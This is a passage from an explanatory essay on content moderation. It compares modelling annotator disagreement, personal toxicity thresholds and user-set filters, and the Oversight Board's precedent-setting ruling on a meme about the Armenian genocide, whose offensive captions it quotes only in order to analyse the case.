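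The second model used annotators' demographic details and their answers to questions about their experiences online. Together, these reduced its error in predicting an individual's rating by 22%, from 0.88 to 0.69 on a five-point scale, and its error in predicting how much annotators would differ by 33%. Predicting disagreement could help a platform decide which posts to escalate. The answers were as useful on their own as the demographic details, so a platform might not need to record people's race or sexuality.

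Deferring to the targeted group works best when its members agree, and the annotators who labelled reclaimed slurs mostly did not. It also requires knowing who the target is, which is unclear in the remark about "these people" destroying everything we built. Even when the group is known, its opinion about what harms it doesn't settle how to weigh that harm against the speaker's interest, which was Douek's question.

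Both methods predate today's models that read policies, and their scores come from research datasets. Chen and Lee's simulations of human moderators suggest that a jury with the same makeup as the general population may still fail to protect a minority.

### Letting users and communities decide

A platform can let people set their own standards instead of choosing one for everyone. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* tested this idea in 2021 with 17,280 Americans, who each rated 20 comments. The researchers looked for the threshold on Perspective API's toxicity scores that best separated what people wanted to see from what they didn't. The best single threshold for everyone was 37% accurate, while individual thresholds averaged 68%.

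The improvement is 31 percentage points, but it looks more important than it is because the starting figure was so low. The researchers chose thresholds to maximise F1, which for the whole group meant hiding nearly every comment. The published scores imply that people wanted to hide only about 35% of the comments, so a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. The researchers also don't describe a test on new comments. A threshold fitted to someone's 20 ratings and tested on the same 20 will look better than it would on the next 20.

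Separate thresholds for each age group raised accuracy by 20.6%, but separate thresholds by political outlook made no difference, and those by race made the result slightly worse. People's tastes evidently differ a great deal within these groups, so a platform that wants to satisfy individuals has to ask them what they prefer.

Personal standards have since moved from experiments into ordinary products. Bluesky lets each user choose whether to hide posts with a particular label, cover them with a warning or show them normally. Reddit's volunteer moderators set standards for whole communities. A model that takes a written policy as input could also apply a user's own rule, such as "hide jokes about dieting, but not recipes".

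A personal filter changes the task from deciding whether a post breaks a common rule to predicting whether one person wants to see it. Two users who disagree can then both get the right answer. Accuracy is still limited because people don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowd workers changed their answers on hard texts often enough to suggest that each departed from their usual answer about 15% of the time. Even a model that always predicted a worker's usual answer would therefore be right about 85% of the time on such texts.

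This works for insults and nudity, which mainly harm people who don't want to see them, but not for a stolen intimate photograph, because hiding it from her own view doesn't protect the woman in it. A community standard has the same weakness if the community exists to attack someone outside it. Users also have to spend time on settings or ratings, and many will keep the platform's default, so the platform still decides for them.

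### Settling a case with reasons

When a post needs one answer for everybody, a platform can appoint a panel to decide the hard case and publish its reasons, which reviewers then follow. Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals in roughly this way.

One of its early cases began that December, when a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of the "two buttons" meme. In the usual cartoon, a sweating man can't decide which of two buttons to press. The user had replaced the man's face with a Turkish flag. One button read "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and the other "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it".

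One moderator thought the meme broke the rule against hate speech, and another the rule against cruelty to victims. Facebook removed it under the cruelty rule. After the user appealed, the company decided that hate speech was the correct reason, but did not tell the user. Its rules allowed people to repeat hateful statements to condemn them, but Facebook argued that this exception didn't apply because the cartoon character might be embracing the two statements as easily as condemning them.

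In May 2021 a majority of the Board overruled Facebook. The majority reasoned that the meme places two options side by side to expose a contradiction, and that the user was mocking people who deny the genocide while also justifying it. They thought the post might also qualify under a satire exception that Facebook had not included in its public rules. A minority thought the user's purpose was too unclear and would have kept the post down. The members disagreed even though they all had time, background research and public comments to draw on.

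The decision nevertheless gives reviewers an answer for the next meme that uses the same format to mock a government's excuses. They now judge whether the new post resembles the old one, rather than what the user meant. They should agree more often when the resemblance is close, which raises the limit on accuracy. But the precedent may be little help if someone posts the same two sentences above a photograph, with no cartoon and no buttons, and reviewers will have to argue about which features of the first case mattered.

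Precedent develops slowly. The Board took five months over one comment, and Facebook was acting on more than a million pieces of content a day at the end of 2020. In her 2022 article, Douek criticised the Board for concentrating on notice, reasons and appeals in single cases while missing aggregate harms and faulty AI. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* points out that in 2020 she had valued the Board as a check on decisions that Facebook made behind closed doors. Both assessments can be right, because a ruling on one meme can expose an unpublished exception that affects thousands of other jokes, even though it can't repair a bad filter.

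A ruling is more useful if the platform adds the case to its policy as a worked example. The policy will soon run out of room for examples if reviewers can use only five or six pages of it. A language model can read hundreds of examples, but someone still has to notice when two of them conflict.
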